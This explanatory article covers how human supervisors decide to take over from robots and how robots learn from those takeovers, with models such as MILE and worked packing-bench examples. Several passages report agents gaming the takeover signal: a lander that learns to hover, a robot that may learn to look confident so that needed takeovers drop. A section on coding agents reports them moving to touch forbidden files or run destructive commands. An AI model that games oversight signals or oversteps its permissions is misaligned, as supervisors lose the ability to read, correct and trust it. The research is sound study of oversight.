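# Legible and predictable robot behavior and takeovers by human supervisors

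## Human supervisors, takeovers and what robots learn from them

Many robots work by themselves while a person watches and can take control. Whether that person steps in depends partly on how well the robot is doing and partly on whether the person can tell what it will do next. Research on predictable and legible robot behavior deals with cases where the robot is doing well but the person can't tell what it will do next, and so stops it when it was about to do the right thing.

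Suppose a robot arm at a packing bench has a red box and a blue box side by side in front of it, and the order is for the red one. The arm reaches straight for the red box, but for the first half of the reach its path is almost the same as the path to the blue box. The person supervising cannot tell which box the gripper will close on, so she takes hold of the arm and steers it to the red one, where it was already going.

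Nothing broke, but the supervisor gave her attention to a robot that did not need it. If the robot learns from takeovers, this one counts as evidence that a good reach was a mistake.

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into planning the work, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. He also lists "explication of intention" as a component of trust in a machine. He calls the art of inferring people's mental models "still very primitive". A supervisor's mental model is what she believes the robot can do and will do next.

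A takeover is any act by the supervisor that stops, overrides or steers the robot. Much of the literature calls this an intervention. If the supervisor guides the robot toward the right behavior and then lets it carry on, as at the packing bench, the takeover is also a correction. Takeovers become a bigger problem as one person watches more robots. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee et al., 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a single driver who oversees a fleet of delivery robots and takes full control only for the last stretch of each trip. While that driver is busy with a robot that didn't need help, nobody is watching the others.

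### Four possible outcomes

Whether a takeover was needed depends on what the robot would have done if left alone.

| | Supervisor takes over | Supervisor leaves the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot would have failed | Needed takeover | Missed takeover |
| Robot would have succeeded | Unnecessary takeover | Correct restraint |

McPherson and colleagues call unnecessary takeovers false positives, because the supervisor judges a robot to be in danger when it is objectively safe. The grab at the packing bench was also precautionary: the supervisor acted before any error was visible because she could not rule one out. Precautionary takeovers can fall in either row of the table. They can be sensible if shipping the wrong box is expensive and a grab takes little effort. Her takeover was unnecessary only in light of what would have happened without it, which she could not have known when she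 acted.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a takeover was needed. Once the supervisor moves the arm, the robot never finishes its own reach, so a needed takeover may look much the same in the log as an unnecessary one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, avoided this problem by deciding beforehand where every reach would end. Sixty people each watched an arm make 64 attempts to put colored shapes into holes of the same color. For half of the participants, the arm was heading for the right hole in 75 percent of the attempts. These participants corrected 9.8 percent of the reaches that would have succeeded and missed 2.8 percent of those that would have failed.

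Over 48 good reaches and 16 bad ones, those rates amount to between four and five unnecessary corrections per person and fifteen or sixteen needed ones. More than a fifth of all corrections were unnecessary, even though people rarely corrected good reaches, because good reaches outnumbered bad ones three to one. The averages pool three styles of motion, one of them deliberately misleading, and people differed so much that a few of them probably made most of the unnecessary corrections.

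### How a takeover becomes training data

A robot's policy is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does next. The simplest way to train one is to have it copy human demonstrations, but small errors then carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors. If the robot acts for itself and a person takes over when things go wrong, the training data comes from the places where the robot actually gets into trouble. A learning algorithm can draw up to three inferences from such a session:

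1. What the supervisor did during the takeover is worth copying.
2. What the robot did just before the takeover was bad.
3. What the robot did while the supervisor left it alone was acceptable.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained the learner only by copying the person. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, made a weighted random choice at every time step between giving control to the person and giving it to the learner, which a driver could experience as lag in the steering. HG-DAgger left the decision to the person. In a test car, the driver turned the wheel to take control and pressed a button to give it back. The algorithm added the driver's actions while in control to its training set and used none of the learner's.

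Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, objected that a robot trained this way may learn to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. Their algorithm uses all three inferences. It learns a cost Q for each action in each situation and sets a threshold B. Q must be at or below B where the supervisor did not step in, but above B for the last 15 steps before a takeover (about three meters of travel for their one-tenth-scale car). During the takeover, the supervisor's action must have a lower Q than any alternative.

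On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 223 samples of human driving, while Spencer and colleagues' new method took 311. But HG-DAgger drove in a jerky, weaving style, since most of what it had copied was abrupt recoveries. On the study's measure of jerkiness, it scored 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver.

How much of the robot's behavior before a takeover should count as bad is a matter of judgment. The car's controller planned fifteen steps ahead. People also react late, so the first moments of a takeover may still be bad. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the bad stretch as running from shortly before the takeover to shortly before the person lets go. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) takes a softer approach, in which the learner still copies from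 all of its experience but gives extra weight to the supervisor's actions and little to the robot's actions just before a takeover.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does not rely on the supervisor's skill. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error toward a higher total reward. The reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. Luo, Dong and colleagues reasoned that noticing a mistake is easier than fixing it well. When a safety driver slams on the brakes right before a collision, the braking is a poor example of how to drive but a clear sign that something had already gone wrong. The method needs no description of the task, but it does need takeovers to be more likely when the robot acts badly.

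Recent data casts some doubt on that assumption. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The ratio between the value of the robot's chosen action and that of the best available action was nearly the same whether or not people took over at that moment. The robot's recent progress was a much better way to tell these moments apart, as people stepped in after it had stalled or lost ground for a while. Their corrections were also worse than the demonstrations people gave when asked to show the task. Eight people is a small group, but on this evidence it seems hard to justify blaming the very last action before a takeover.

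Q-OIL, another learning method, is a good example of current practice. It assumes that the robot also gets an ordinary reward for finishing the task, and it adds a bonus to each step on which the supervisor was in control, so that the robot tries more of what the supervisor did. In a naive version, the robot would learn to get itself rescued, because reinforcement learning passes credit backward in time and would also credit the steps that led up to the rescue.

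To prevent this, Teegavarapu and colleagues train two critics, which are learned estimates of how much reward will follow an action. One is trained only on the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first critic's estimate of future reward, so the bonus stays at the steps where takeovers happened and fades from the data as takeovers become rare. Success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a second learned agent to time interventions and keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

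### Wrong labels and inherited caution

The effect of the grab at the packing bench depends on what the robot's algorithm infers from it. A robot that only copies the supervisor is not misled, because the supervisor steered to the red box, which was correct. Wang and colleagues argue that unnecessary corrections mislead a learner less than missed ones, because an unnecessary correction still shows the right goal, while a missed one can make a failure look like approved behavior.

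That holds as long as the supervisor supplies a correction and the robot learns from its content. It fails when the robot learns from the timing of the takeover. Expert Intervention Learning would mark the last stretch of a good reach as bad, and RLIF would penalize it. It also fails with an emergency stop, which gives the robot no correction to copy.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) base their method in *MILE* on a probability model of the takeover decision. They point out that a supervisor has to decide whether to take over before she sees the robot's next action, so she acts on what she expects it to be. A takeover label is therefore evidence about her prediction as much as about the robot's behavior, and most learning algorithms have no way to separate the two.

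Suppose, as an invented example, that the supervisor grabs the arm in three out of ten straight reaches, all of which would have succeeded. Under RLIF's reward, a straight reach gets about −0.3 on average, while an arm that just hovers above the bench gets 0 if nobody grabs it. Nothing in the reward favors packing boxes, so the robot would learn to hover instead of reach.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, produced this effect in a simulated lunar lander. Their supervisor was a program that pressed an emergency stop whenever the craft came down too fast near the ground. A lander can avoid that stop by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and with RLIF it learned to stay up. Many different policies may avoid takeovers equally well. Only the best policy is left if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action,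 but many remain if she stops only one particular error, and most of those may be useless at the task. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the gap in true performance between the best and the worst policy she would leave alone.

These stops were justified. The same paper also tested false stops, and it mattered a good deal whether they were random. The paper's method, RIFT, penalizes takeovers but also keeps the robot close to its starting policy. When random false stops were frequent enough to hit 80 percent of otherwise clean flights, RIFT still landed successfully 92 percent of the time. Its success rate fell to 61 percent only when that figure reached 99 percent. Random false stops penalize good and bad flying alike, so they do little to push the policy toward either.

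The result was different when the stopping rule covered descent speeds that a good pilot uses. The RLIF lander again avoided the ground. The RIFT lander did land, but it approached the site more slowly than the expert or its own starting policy had, and more slowly than the task required.

Takeovers that come from uncertainty probably resemble this second case. They cluster where the robot's movement is hard to interpret, such as the middle of a reach between two boxes, so the penalties are concentrated there too. All this evidence comes from simulated supervisors, though, and a real one would not watch a lander hover forever. If people step in when progress stalls, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, they would soon take over from a robot that refused to act. They might not take over from one that approached at half speed but kept making visible progress. Caution learned from human supervisors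 is therefore more likely to make a robot slow than to make it stop acting.

### Predictable and legible behavior

One response is to repair the learning algorithm. Another is to prevent unnecessary takeovers by making the robot's movement easier to read. Researchers distinguish two kinds of readability. Behavior is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly.

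Predictability and legibility call for different paths when a robot arm at a packing bench reaches for a red box beside a blue one. The straight line to the red box is predictable because it is the path people imagine when told that the arm is going for red. It is not very legible, because its first half could equally lead to the blue box. A legible reach swings out to the red side from the start, which makes the path longer but lets an observer rule out the blue box within the first few centimeters.

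The supervisor knows which box the robot should take but not which one it is heading for. A reach that swings toward red, the correct box, lets her relax early. If the robot has picked the blue box by mistake, a legible reach swings toward blue and she can step in sooner. In principle, legibility should therefore prevent unnecessary takeovers and speed up needed ones. But it helps only with mistakes about the goal, since an arm can swing clearly toward the right box and still drop it. The exaggerated path may also look odd to a supervisor who expected a straight line, which could give her a reason to grab the arm.

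The number of takeovers alone cannot show whether readable behavior works, because it also falls if a smooth, confident-looking robot makes people slower to step in when it is about to fail. A robot trained to avoid takeovers could learn to look this way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that fewer takeovers need not mean improvement if failures increase. It recommends that logs record what triggered each takeover and how the attempt ended, and keep the motion the robot proposed separate from the one it carried out. With records like these, experimenters can test whether readable behavior removes unnecessary takeovers while keeping the needed ones.

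## How uncertainty about a robot's next move leads to a takeover

A supervisor who grabs a robot arm mid-reach has quickly compared what she would do with what she thinks the arm is about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık expressed this comparison as a formula in MILE (model-based intervention learning). The formula shows how a supervisor can take over from a robot even when it is doing nothing wrong.

### The takeover decision as a formula

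In the model, the probability that the supervisor takes over at a given moment is

P(takeover) = Φ(value of her own action − expected value of the robot's action − cost of stepping in)

The value of an action measures how well the rest of the task should go after it. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume a skilled but imperfect supervisor. If she took control, she would choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely, but bad ones remain possible. The full model averages the formula over all the actions she might choose.

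The expected value of the robot's next action is the average value of the actions the supervisor thinks it might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Those weights are her mental model of the robot. The robot's actual next action is not part of this calculation because she has to decide whether to take over before she sees it. Two supervisors can therefore watch the same good reach, and one will let the robot continue while the other grabs the arm, only because they expected different things.

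The cost term represents the effort of taking control. A supervisor who can step in without effort may meddle all the time, but if stepping in is hard work, she will do it only when the difference in value is large. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes 84 percent and −1 becomes 16 percent. The curve is gradual because people do not decide the same way every time.

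The stakes affect the decision to take over through the value the supervisor places on each possible outcome. Korkmaz and Bıyık describe a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. A supervisor is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even if she thinks a collision is equally likely in both cases.

A robot cannot observe how much a person values each action, so the model uses action probabilities, which the robot can estimate. Under the exponential rule, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, because the normalizing constant cancels. The robot then learns two policies, one for what the supervisor would do and one for what she expects the robot to do, by fitting both to the record of when she did and did not take over.

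Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people, who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. Each person first watched three of the robot's attempts to get a sense of its abilities. People then intervened about 30 to 40 percent of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than both a rule that always predicted no takeover and a neural network trained to classify takeovers from earlier rounds.

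That result supports the formula as a whole, but not the belief term itself. Korkmaz and Bıyık inferred the mental model from the takeovers and from recordings of the robot, and assumed it was accurate. They did not ask people what they expected the arm to do.

They also set the cost and the steepness of the curve by hand for each task. When the supervisor expects the robot to do exactly as well as she would, their settings imply a 24 percent chance of a takeover in the block task and about 0.1 percent in a simulated lunar lander. Whether the predicted chance rises or falls is therefore more informative than its exact value.

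### A worked example

In the packing bench example, suppose the supervisor's own action is worth 1, since she would steer the arm to the red box. A correct reach by the robot is also worth 1, a wrong one is worth −3, and stepping in carries a penalty of 1. If she assigns probability p to the arm heading for the red box, the robot's action has an expected value of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. The probability of a takeover is then Φ(1 − (4p − 3) − 1) = Φ(3 − 4p).

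The second column of the table gives the results for three levels of belief. The other two columns each change one number. One makes the error milder, worth −1 instead of −3, and the other raises the penalty for stepping in from 1 to 3.

| Belief that the arm is right | Takeover probability | With a milder error | With a higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 82% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
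| 0.95 | 21% | 18% | 0.3% |

During the first half of a straight reach, the supervisor's estimate of the probability that the arm is right stays at 0.5, so she will probably grab the arm whether it is right or wrong. If the arm swings clearly toward one box, her estimate rises to 0.95 when the arm is right and falls to 0.05 when it is wrong. Readable intent should therefore reduce takeovers of a correct robot, in this example from 84 to 21 percent, and increase takeovers of a wrong one from 84 to 99.7 percent.

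How readable motion changes the total number of takeovers depends on how often the robot is right and how much effort a takeover needs. Suppose the arm goes for the correct box in 75 of 100 reaches, and the supervisor knows this but cannot tell the reaches apart. She gives every reach a 0.75 chance of being correct and takes over in half of them, or about 37 good ones and 13 bad ones. With readable reaches, she would take over in 16 good ones and all 25 bad ones. The drop in the total from 50 to 41 understates the improvement, because she would also interrupt fewer good reaches and stop every bad one.

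When taking over is more trouble, readable motion increases takeovers instead of reducing them. The supervisor would take over in only about 2 of the 100 unreadable reaches, because grabbing the arm is rarely worth it. With readable motion, she would take over in about 20, and nearly all of those takeovers would be needed. An experimenter who judged readable motion by whether it reduced takeovers would call this a failure, even though the supervisor would now catch most of the errors.

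Some evidence suggests that people intervene more readily when they can do so without taking over fully. In *Take the Wheel*, Mok, Johns and colleagues (2016) put drivers in a simulated automated car that sometimes weaved within its lane. Of ten drivers who could nudge the steering wheel without switching the automation off, nine intervened. Of ten who could intervene only by taking over fully, five did. Four of those five tried to nudge the wheel first, though nobody had told them it might work. The groups were small, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. The drivers could also see the weaving, so the experiment doesn't show whether uncertainty about the car's next move leads to takeovers.

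The example treats each reach as a single decision, but the model applies the formula at every time step. If the chance of a takeover is 21 percent at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one takeover in ten steps is 91 percent. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is watching, and people who trust a robot tend to watch it less.

### Risk aversion and deadlines

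In the formula, uncertainty affects the takeover probability only through the expected value. An arm with an even chance of being right, worth 1, or wrong, worth −3, has an expected value of −1. An arm that is certain to do something mediocre worth −1 has the same takeover probability, 84 percent. Many people, however, would be more eager to stop the unpredictable arm.

A risk-averse supervisor marks down an uncertain outcome in proportion to its variance. If the markdown for the coin flip is 1, the takeover probability for that arm rises to 98 percent, while the certain, mediocre arm stays at 84 percent. At a belief of 0.95, little variance remains, so the markdown is only 0.19 and the probability rises from 21 to 27 percent. Risk aversion makes her take over more often overall, but most of the increase comes with robots she cannot read, which makes readable motion somewhat more valuable.

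Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current state, whereas people sometimes wait to see whether the robot fails in a way they can still fix. If a supervisor loses nothing by waiting, uncertainty in the middle of a reach is no reason to take over.

The same numbers show why. Suppose that the supervisor's belief is 0.5 and that her decisions have no randomness. If she takes over at once, she gets 1 minus the cost of 1, which is 0. If she never takes over, she gets −1 on average. If she can wait until the arm's goal is clear, half the time it is right and she gets 1 without taking over, and half the time she takes over and gets 0. Waiting is worth 0.5 on average, more than either alternative.

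A deadline can make waiting impossible. Suppose that a reach lasts two seconds and that she needs 0.7 seconds to react and take hold of the arm, so she must decide within the first 1.3 seconds. If the paths to the two boxes separate after one second, she can wait to see which one the arm takes. If they separate after 1.6 seconds, she has to decide without that information, and she grabs the arm because grabbing is worth 0 and letting it continue is worth −1. Half of those grabs will turn out to be unnecessary, even though each was the best decision given what she knew.

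Readable motion should therefore help most when it makes the robot's path clear before the supervisor's deadline for taking over instead of after it. Making the path clear at 0.5 seconds instead of 1 second does little if she could wait until 1.3 seconds. The deadline depends on what is at stake, so she has plenty of time with a box that she can put back but hardly any with a glass jar. The deadline she perceives also matters, and it depends on her perceived safe set, the states from which she believes the robot can still avoid harm.

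A robot could also postpone the deadline by slowing down while its goal is unclear. That may backfire, because supervisors also take over when a robot is slow.

### When progress stalls

In Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a competing model of the supervisor, based on their finding that people step in after progress has stalled. The model compares the value of the robot's current situation with the value of its situation k time steps earlier. It then assigns the supervisor one of two probabilities of taking over, using the higher one if the gain is smaller than a threshold. The model does not represent what she thinks the robot will do next.

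The eight participants were already familiar with operating robots remotely. They supervised the arm while it learned, watching two camera views, and could take control with a hand-held 3D mouse. The sessions produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded transitions between time steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues then used a value function they had trained separately to estimate progress at each moment. Estimated progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task.

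On data not used to fit it, the model based on stalled progress caught 61 percent of real interventions, and 17.5 percent of the moments it flagged were real interventions. For a model based on how bad the robot's current action was, those figures were 45 and 11 percent. Random guessing at the rate humans intervened scored 8 percent on both measures. Stalled progress was the best predictor of the three, though more than four out of five of its alarms were false.

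In a separate test, the progress model ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real supervisors had, so it is a useful stand-in for people in simulation. But a model can produce the right ranking without describing how supervisors think.

The data rules out a supervisor with no memory who responds only to the quality of the robot's current action. It also casts doubt on another part of MILE, the idea that people step in when their own action would be clearly better than the robot's. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. About 30 percent of the stretches under human control moved the robot further from its goal. People may overrate their own next move, or they may take over with a longer plan that a single action does not reveal.

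But the data cannot rule out the uncertainty account. MILE depends on what the supervisor believes, and Teegavarapu and colleagues did not measure beliefs or include MILE's formula in their prediction test. A robot that has been pushing at the same spot for five seconds has given her good reason to think its next move will be useless too. Stalls may therefore lead to takeovers by lowering her belief p. The version of MILE that Korkmaz and Bıyık ran would miss much of this because its networks received only the current state and the previous three, but a longer memory would fix that without changing the formula.

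Participants also had little to be uncertain about, because each task had a fixed goal and a fixed starting position for the arm. They didn't have to guess which of two boxes it was moving toward. The robot was still learning and often failed, and according to the paper, participants stepped in when they judged its behavior unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If they had also been instructed to do this, the finding partly reflects that instruction.

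An experiment could test whether supervisors take over because they are unsure of a robot's goal or because its progress has stalled. One robot would move steadily along an ambiguous path, and another would pause on the way to an obvious goal. Takeovers of the first would suggest that uncertainty is a cause, and takeovers of the second would suggest that stalled progress is.

Operators' own explanations give the stall account some support. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a tracked robot exploring four simulated tunnels and could redirect it once in each. When asked why they had stepped in, they mostly said that the robot had stopped, met an obstacle or returned to places it had already explored. But the researchers had planned a failure in every recording, so these were also the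 most obvious reasons to give.

The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. One intermediate participant left it against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes recovered after that long.

Everyone saw the same robot stall in the same place, so the stall alone cannot explain the difference. People probably differed in what they expected the robot to do next, which is the part of the decision that MILE represents and the progress model leaves out. But Jiang and colleagues did not ask about those expectations, and experienced operators may also differ in patience or in how much they like to interfere.

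Jiang and colleagues simulated what happened after novices stepped in early. The robot did not cover significantly more area than it did alone, and in one of the four tunnels it did better without human help. Among the 19 people who gave ratings, novices were still as confident in their interventions as experienced operators were.

### Reasons drivers give

Vehicle data alone can't show how many everyday takeovers come from uncertainty, because researchers also need to know why people took over. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) therefore collected drivers' own explanations. For a week, 17 Porsche employees commuted in a car that controlled its own speed while they steered. After each intervention, they recorded a voice note describing the situation, their reason and what they had wanted instead. This produced 3,335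 annotated interventions over 93 hours, or one every 1.7 minutes.

| Reason | Share, each driver weighted equally | Share of all interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | 57.8% |
| Traffic the system was not built to handle | 27.7% | 24.0% |
| Wrong data from sensors or maps | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6.0% | 6.5% |

Preference was by far the most common reason for intervening. The drivers knew what the car would do and wanted something else. In roughly a sixth of all interventions, they only flicked a lever to raise the set speed, usually to slightly above the legal limit. Traffic was the next most common reason, and uncertainty played little part there either. For example, a driver who brakes for a red light in a car that cannot respond to traffic lights knows that it won't stop.

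MILE can account for all of these cases because its formula needs only a difference in value, whatever its source. For example, a driver who confidently expects the car to take a roundabout too slowly has a reason to press the accelerator. So even if the model predicted takeovers perfectly, it would not show that uncertainty caused them.

The study had no category for uncertainty, so some interventions caused by it may have been recorded under other categories. A driver who doubts that the car will slow down for a bend might brake and then report that she prefers a lower speed. But most of the preference interventions made the car go faster, and a person who is worried about a car's next move does not usually speed it up. The preference interventions that slowed the car down made up roughly 9 percent of all interventions. About 3 percent more were for vehicles ahead that the car had failed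 to detect, where the driver may have been unsure whether it had detected them. About an eighth of all interventions could therefore involve doubt about the car's next move, though the true share is probably smaller.

Schwager and colleagues also chose participants who were likely to be certain of what the system would do. All of them already knew the system and drove a familiar route, because earlier trials had shown that newcomers used it more cautiously and needed time to learn it before they began correcting it. The figures therefore describe experienced users of a simple system and are weak evidence of how someone would behave in her first week with a robot.

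Data from everyday driving with more capable systems also suggests that many takeovers are planned. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 739 takeovers by 16 drivers of cars with Cadillac's Super Cruise or Tesla's Autopilot, which both steer and control speed. In about two out of five cases with location data, the car left the highway within a minute of the takeover. The drivers did not give reasons, so some of these may be coincidences, but a driver who switches off the automation shortly before an exit most likely does so because of the exit.

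### Interruptions of coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and run software on a user's instructions, offer a much larger record of people stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code, the company's agent, in 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Experienced users interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns.

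Interruptions became more common as people got used to the agent. If they came mainly from not knowing what it would do, they should have become rarer. The comparison is imperfect, though, because new users more often approve each action before it happens and so have less need to interrupt. The agent ran without any manual approval in about 20 percent of newer users' sessions and over 40 percent of the most experienced users' sessions.

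Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which fits the idea that people respond to stalled progress. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include uncertainty about what the agent would do next. However, Claude sorted the interruptions by reason, and a user who stops an agent out of unease may well phrase it as a correction.

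In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code at a similar rate, in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns. Far more often, after about 46 percent of prompts, they let it finish and then objected. This fits the reasoning about deadlines, since most changes to code are easy to undo and a user who is unsure what the agent will do can wait and see.

People do step in early when an action is harder to undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they intervened. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or had changed more than the developer had asked for (51 percent). But 35 percent had stepped in because the agent was about to modify files it should not touch, and 34 percent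 because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Respondents could choose several answers, so these figures do not show how often each kind of intervention happens.

Developers who stop a coding agent before it changes a file or runs a command are taking a precaution, but they are not necessarily uncertain about what the agent will do. Coding agents often display a command and ask for permission before running it, so the developer can read the next move in full. Many of these takeovers may happen because the agent's intent was clear, as when a supervisor takes over a legible robot arm that is reaching for the wrong box.

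### The most direct evidence

Better evidence for the uncertainty account would come from a robot that always acts correctly, in situations that differ in how easily people can tell that it will. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) came close to this in a driving-simulator study, *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* An automated car had to use the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle that blocked its own lane. The car never asked for help, and the 23 participants knew it wouldn't, but they did not know that it could handle every situation by itself.

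They took over in 57 of 276 overtaking maneuvers, and every one of these takeovers was unnecessary. How often they did so depended heavily on the oncoming traffic:

| Oncoming traffic | What the car did | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Overtook without stopping | 8 of 92 (9%) |
| A stream of nearby vehicles | Stopped, waited, then overtook | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| One distant vehicle | Stopped, waited, then overtook | 34 of 92 (37%) |

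When the road was empty or had a steady stream of traffic, it was obvious whether the car should go or wait. People took over most when a single vehicle was about 24 seconds away and the car might have done either. They said they doubted whether the car had detected the distant vehicle, and some complained that its display did not show oncoming traffic. About half of all takeovers happened during the approach, before the car started to move into the other lane.

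The comparison also suggests that stalled progress isn't the only reason people take over. The car stopped and waited in both situations, but people took over more than twice as often when it waited for the distant vehicle as when it waited for the nearby stream. People seem much less bothered by a stop when the reason for it is obvious.

Impatience is harder to rule out. A driver who thinks 24 seconds is plenty of time may take over because she disagrees with the car's decision to wait, not because she is unsure what it will do. Some participants called the car too slow or too cautious, and participants who took over completed the maneuver faster than the car did when the oncoming vehicle was distant. Muslim and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people took over because the car's driving seemed unsafe, not because they wanted to attempt a maneuver the car treated as unsafe.

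A driver can be sure that a car will overtake and still be afraid that it will do so at the wrong moment, so participants' stated expectations do not contradict the uncertainty account. After 83 percent of the maneuvers, they said that they had expected the car to overtake, and most of those who took over or wanted to had expected it too. But they had already seen the car overtake in practice, and the question covered only whether they expected it to overtake, not whether they knew when it would pull out or thought it had detected the oncoming vehicle.

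If people had taken over as rarely with the distant vehicle as with the nearby stream, there would have been 19 fewer takeovers, a third of the total. That is a rough estimate of how many takeovers ambiguity caused in an experiment designed to include it, though some of them were due to impatience. All the participants were researchers at a car research institute, and most had probably thought about automated driving more than the average driver has. They also reported 108 maneuvers in which they wanted to take over but did not, so counting takeovers misses some of the unease that the car caused.

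## Planning motion that matches expectation or reveals the goal

Drivers in the overtaking study took over most often when they could not tell whether the car would pull out or wait. A robot arm can reduce this kind of doubt by choosing a path that shows early which box it is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) expresses this idea in formulas that a motion planner can use, and much of the later research on readable robots builds on them.

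### The formulas

Predictability and legibility both depend on a cost function, C, which assigns a number to every path the robot could take. C represents what the observer expects the robot to keep low. If she expects an arm to move directly to its goal, C could be the length of its path.

The most predictable path from a starting position S to a goal G is the one with the lowest cost:

predictable path = the path from S to G that minimizes C

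In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give every path a predictability score of exp(−C), where C measures how wasteful the path is, so the score drops quickly as waste increases. They took the idea from psychology, where experiments suggest that people, including infants, expect anyone with a goal to pursue it efficiently.

For legibility, the observer reasons from the path to the goal. She has watched the arm travel from S to its current position Q, and she weighs up how well each possible goal would explain what she saw. By Bayes' rule, the probability she gives to goal G is

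P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))] × P(G)

V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of any path from Q to G, and V(S, G) is the lowest cost of any path from the start S to G. P(G) is the probability she gave G before the arm moved, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The term in square brackets compares the lowest-cost path to G that begins with the observed movement with the lowest-cost path overall. It equals 1 if the arm has so far followed a lowest-cost path to G, and it shrinks toward 0 as the detour grows.

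Strictly, the observer should consider every path the arm might take to finish its motion, treating less efficient paths as exponentially less likely. Dragan and Srinivasa replace all of these with the single most efficient path, which keeps the calculation simple enough for a planner to repeat many times.

The legibility of a path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, during the movement:

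legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration. An early hint then counts for much more than one at the end, when the arm has nearly arrived and its goal is obvious. The planner starts with the most predictable path and bends it a little at a time in whatever direction raises the score.

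### A worked example with two boxes

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the red box is at (1, 2) and the blue box is at (−1, 2). The arm is reaching for the red box, the observer at first thinks both boxes are equally likely targets, and the cost function is path length. Each box is 2.24 from the start.

Halfway along the straight path to the red box, the hand is at (0.5, 1). It has traveled 1.12 and has 1.12 to go, so the bracket for red is exp(−1.12 − 1.12) / exp(−2.24) = 1. The blue box is 1.80 away, so its bracket is 0.504. The probability of red is 1 / (1 + 0.504) = 0.66.

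Now suppose the hand first swings out to (1, 0.6) and then turns toward the red box. At the turn it has traveled 1.17, about as far as before, and it is 1.40 from red and 2.44 from blue. The brackets are 0.719 and 0.254, so the probability of red is 0.74. The path is about 15 percent longer than the straight one. At constant speed, the legibility score rises from 0.61 to 0.66 and the predictability score falls from 0.11 to 0.08.

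These numbers depend on how strongly the observer reacts to wasted distance. Tripling every cost would give probabilities of 0.89 and 0.96 at the two positions.

The example also shows why predictability and legibility conflict. At the start of the straight path, each centimeter brings the hand 1 cm closer to red, but also 0.6 cm closer to blue. Moving 1 cm directly sideways brings it only 0.45 cm closer to red, but takes it 0.45 cm further from blue. The sideways move makes less than half the progress toward red, but distinguishes red from blue more than twice as well. An efficient path is ambiguous when its start would also be a good start toward another goal. If the boxes were on opposite sides of the hand, the straight path would also be the most legible.

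A supervisor rarely starts with even odds, because she knows which box the order is for and roughly how often the robot gets it right. Suppose she expects it to be right three times in four and, as in the earlier packing-bench example, takes over with probability Φ(3 − 4p), where p is her belief that the arm is right. At the moments compared above, detours would improve her takeover decisions, but not by much. The detour toward the correct box would lower the chance of a takeover from 34 to 28 percent, and a matching detour toward the wrong box would raise it from 72 to 83 percent.

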